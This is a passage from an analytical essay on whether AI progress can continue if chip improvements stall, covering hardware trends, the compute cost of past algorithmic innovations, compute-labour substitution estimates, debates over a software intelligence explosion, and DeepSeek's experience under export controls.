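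A rise in the index doesn't show why models improved, since better training data or more practice by trial and error would raise it without any change in chips. The index also lags behind changes in hardware because developers keep using a leading chip for years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The index could therefore keep rising through 2027 even if chips had stopped improving in 2026. It could also go flat because of a shortage of memory chips while AI chips kept improving.

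Data movement is a separate reason to take 2027 seriously. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year, training runs will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2027. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected clusters of H100s to start losing efficiency at roughly that scale because of data movement. Faster links or larger batches would push that date back.

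Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, will test whether hardware is still improving more directly than any model's score. TSMC makes Rubin with a process that fits about 1.4 times as many transistors into the same area as Blackwell's, and higher clock speeds might bring the total gain in 16-bit arithmetic to about a factor of two. Nvidia has announced a 3.3-fold gain in 8-bit arithmetic, but much of that could come from devoting more of the chip to small number formats. If Rubin gives buyers clearly more 16-bit arithmetic and more memory bandwidth per dollar, chips have not stopped improving. If the gains appear only at 4 and 8 bits, or the price rises as fast as the speed, Dettmers's case that hardware progress is close to a stop will be much stronger than it was in 2025.

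## Can better algorithms be found without more chips?

Researchers could still look for better algorithms if chips stopped improving or their laboratory couldn't buy more. Their progress would depend on how much computing the search takes.

Researchers mostly can't work out from theory whether a change to a neural network will help. Noam Shazeer, who proposed the SwiGLU activation function in 2020, knew it worked because he had trained networks with and without it, but he offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence". A developer with a new idea typically trains a few small models with and without it, checks whether the difference persists as the models get bigger, and then tries the idea on a larger model before using it in an expensive final run. Of these tests, the one on the larger model needs the most compute. A test using one percent of the compute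 that xAI used for Grok 4 would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about two months on 1,000 H100s running at full speed.

Testing algorithms only on small networks is risky, because some methods help only in big networks and others stop helping there. A laboratory with only small machines would discard some good ideas and keep some bad ones. So researchers may need large machines to tell which algorithms are good, as well as to run them.

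### What past ideas cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that went into the first stage of training two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (A model is open if its developer publishes the weights.) For each innovation, he went back to the original paper, added up the compute for every model its authors had trained, and worked out the combined speed of their chips. These are some of his estimates:

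| Innovation | Purpose | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Replaces the LSTM | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales numbers between layers more cheaply | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the data needed for training across chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

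The transformer took little computation to develop. One H100 at full speed could repeat all the arithmetic in the original experiments in about 11 hours. ZeRO needed hardly any arithmetic but a lot of chips, because nobody can test a method for coordinating hundreds of chips with only eight. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many of these produce the same result as an older method but faster, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model.

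Barnett then asked which of the 36 would have been possible under a limit on computing. Capping either total operations at the level of GPT-2 or hardware at eight H100s would have ruled out about half. He concludes that such caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it in rival countries.

But half of the innovations isn't necessarily half of the progress, because a slightly better way of rescaling numbers counts as much as the transformer. In the MIT estimates, most of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between weights and text. The transformer would easily have met the cap, but the better balance would have exceeded it, because Hoffmann and colleagues found it by training more than 400 models, which together took far more compute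 than GPT-2.

The catalogue also leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that an idea built on, and later tests at larger scale. If nine ideas fail for every one that works, and each takes about the same compute to try, a success takes ten times the compute reported in its paper. But researchers under a cap would be more careful. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or leave their chips running for longer. Researchers therefore used at least as much compute as Barnett's figures show, but they may have needed less than that.

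Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop a new idea grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Chips' performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The trend may mean that the easy ideas are running out, or just that people with more chips run bigger experiments. Even at the 2028 level, an idea would take only a tenth to a hundredth of the resources used to train a leading model in 2025.

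### Trading experiments for researchers

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips might compensate by hiring more or better researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies that minimize their costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

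Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express research effort as

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal, K and L both start at 1, and the laboratory gets ten times as much labour but no more compute. If σ is 2.58, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.612, and 10^0.612 is about 4.1. The average of 1 and 4.1 is 2.55, and raising that to the power 1/0.612 gives 4.6, the factor by which research effort increases. At σ = 1, it increases by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. At σ = 0, it depends only on the scarcer input, so the extra labour adds nothing.

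| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below 1, there is a ceiling that no number of researchers can exceed. The middle rows differ little with ten times the labour and become distinguishable only with a far larger increase.

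Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies responded by using far more compute per employee, which gives an estimate of 2.58. If that estimate is right, labour is a good substitute for compute.

They also tried a second model, in which the input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Cheaper chips don't make more of these experiments possible if the largest runs grow faster than chip prices fall. The second model gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.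 The same 27 observations therefore support either the top or the bottom row of the table, depending on the model.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but steady, the first estimate would hardly change. The second depends much more on the assumption, which implies that every company in every year had enough research compute for exactly a third of a frontier-sized run. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never varies, and very little can be learned from the data about how companies trade experiments for staff. Whitfill and Wu accept that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

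The first model uses raw compute as its input. If that were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The estimate of 2.58 also falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but only 0.89 is below 1. The difference may not matter soon, because with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 would be nearly 300 times the present speed.

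### Davidson's case against a bottleneck

The elasticity matters most for what might happen once AI systems can do AI research themselves. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that progress might then accelerate, because each better algorithm would produce better AI researchers, who would find the next algorithm sooner. They call this a software intelligence explosion because it wouldn't require more hardware. The best objection is probably that there wouldn't be enough compute for experiments, which Davidson tries to answer in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

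Some critics use elasticities estimated for other industries. In American manufacturing, one estimate for labour and capital is 0.7, which would cap AI research at about six times its present speed. Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide. The studies behind such figures typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of workers to machines, while a software explosion would involve changes of many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company became as good as its best. Measured elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and AIs doing research might reorganise a laboratory in days.

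He finds any ceiling below ten implausible, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, abandon the bad ones early and remove waste from every program. He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which gives a ceiling of at least 32 if the weights are equal.

This is a judgement about researchers who don't exist yet, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a lower ceiling. Some of the savings he lists can also be made only once. After researchers have removed the waste from an experiment, the remaining computation still has to run, and if it takes a month, even a million researchers will wait a month for the result. AI researchers also run on chips, so a company that runs more of them has fewer chips left for experiments, unless it can reduce the computation each one needs.

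The growth of the field is better evidence for him. The largest training runs have grown about a billionfold since AlexNet, while the number of good researchers has grown far less. Yet companies still compete fiercely for both chips and researchers. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, companies would by now have more chips than their staff could use, and further chips would be nearly worthless to them.

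That argument works if the concern is a shortage of raw compute, but not if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because those experiments have grown along with the supply of chips. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller experiments. Davidson also argues that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips could support fell, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips.

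But algorithms improved while training runs were growing very quickly. If most of the gains came from changes that help more at larger scale, as the MIT experiments suggest, then each increase in computing power may have made new improvements easy to find. A laboratory with fixed hardware wouldn't get this benefit. The past decade doesn't show how long progress would last on fixed hardware, because no leading laboratory has had to work under that limit.

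Davidson also points out that AI can improve in several ways, such as through better data, better tools around an existing model and better use of small experiments. If any one of these needs little compute, researchers can pursue it and keep making progress even if the others stall. This is a good reason not to apply a single elasticity to the whole field, though it assumes that the low-compute approach can produce enough improvement on its own.

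Overall, he gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. He expects a compute bottleneck to make little difference until research labour has grown more than a thousandfold, but the formula suggests the effect would be noticeable sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, research runs 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83, the lower end of his range.

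### Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or hardware. They multiply three quantities:

return on research × extra research effort per point of capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

The return on research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast the effort behind them grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points. Each further point therefore has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. This is a demanding requirement, since Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are only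 one point apart.

To see whether AI meets the 15% threshold, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, any benefit was hard to detect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), short of the 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain. If it was only twofold, it would be about 4% per point. But they also think the benefit per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

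Cunningham and colleagues leave open how well labour can substitute for the compute used in experiments. If it substitutes poorly, each further improvement in AI will bring less benefit as AI labour becomes plentiful, and an acceleration that had started could stop. They also describe, but don't quantify, a slower loop in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips. AI may also improve only some parts of the work, including some, like utilisation, that can't rise past a fixed limit.

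Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two things that Cunningham's team combine: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. He argues that both have to improve quickly. If AI became extremely efficient but could do only 80% of the tasks, progress would end up limited by how quickly people did the rest. Even if AI could do almost every task, without efficiency gains a fixed stock of chips would support a fixed number of automated researchers, who would find each improvement harder than the last.

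Tadepalli estimates the return on research separately for efficiency and capability, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1. Efficiency has grown at about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale and research staff at 0.86, so the return for efficiency is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a likely range of 0.45 to 2.52. The return for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He estimated it from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, assuming that a system can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs.

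He counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. Experiment compute, he writes, "appears nowhere in the model". He does use an elasticity, with a central value of 0.61, but it describes how well one research task can substitute for another. He also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any person, except as a gain in efficiency, and he never lets AI take over the last human tasks. Those two omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is, while leaving out experiments could make it look more likely.

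A rough calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, shows how much experiments could matter. On the same logarithmic scale, they estimate that a laboratory's research compute grows at 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, so total research input grows at about 1.15. Algorithms improved at 1.1, and dividing that by the growth in input gives a return of about 0.96. If compute is fixed, only labour can grow, and because labour has a third of the weight, the return drops to about 0.3, far too low for progress to sustain itself. The same adjustment would also reduce Tadepalli's 1.07 for efficiency to about 0.3.

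Davidson would object that effective compute can grow even when the number of chips is fixed, because if an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs then grow as algorithms improve, and the return goes back up to 0.96, close to the threshold. So the outcome depends heavily on whether small experiments are informative enough, or whether researchers have to keep testing near the size of the largest models.

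A laboratory could test whether finding better algorithms requires more compute by randomly giving its teams different amounts and comparing what they discover. Ho and Whitfill want companies to do this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Laboratories with fewer chips

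Without such an experiment, the closest substitute is the record of companies that have had to manage with less hardware. DeepSeek, the best-known case, trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. The final run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of what Meta had used for its largest Llama 3 model a few months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did at least as well as that model.

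Barnett found that 5 of the 17 innovations he listed for DeepSeek's V3 came from DeepSeek itself, although he warns that developers tend to cite their own work. One of them is a form of attention that shrinks the key-value cache, which helps most when memory is scarce. This fits his suggestion that scarcity would push researchers towards ideas that save compute.

However, DeepSeek still had many chips, though fewer than its American rivals. Before the export controls began, its parent company had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, equivalent to about 3,000 H100s, or nearly 400 times the hypothetical cap of eight. The published cost of training V3 also excluded the earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek is good evidence that a laboratory can find valuable algorithms without the world's largest cluster, but we can't infer from it what a laboratory with eight chips would find.

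Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If leading developers increase their training compute fivefold a year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 2.5-fold in four months. At that rate, a company with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute would be about ten months behind. So if the companies that make open models have only a tenth of the compute, they are making up a good part of the difference in some other way.

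The lag between open and closed models is an imperfect measure of the effect of a chip shortage, because Meta has released open models while owning one of the largest collections of GPUs in the world, and closed developers sometimes hold back a finished model for months, during which outsiders can't compare it with open ones.

It is also easier to reproduce an advance than to discover it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that had learned to reason at length through trial and error. OpenAI kept the details of the training secret, but four months later DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and an account of its method. DeepSeek's researchers still had to work out the details, but they knew that the approach worked and was worth a large share of their compute. If a leader has to test twenty ideas to find a good one, a follower who knows which one worked may need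 only one or two tests, and can save more through distillation.

But following other companies still takes compute. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, with far smaller budgets than OpenAI, spent most of their research and development compute on things other than final training runs. They probably needed many experiments to make other people's ideas work, or to find ideas that nobody had published.

Barnett may therefore be right that export controls do little to slow algorithmic progress in China, since researchers elsewhere can still run large experiments and publish some of what they learn. A cap on every laboratory's chips, however, would also leave fewer discoveries to follow. We can't tell how much this would slow everyone down from a four-month lag measured while the leaders keep adding chips.
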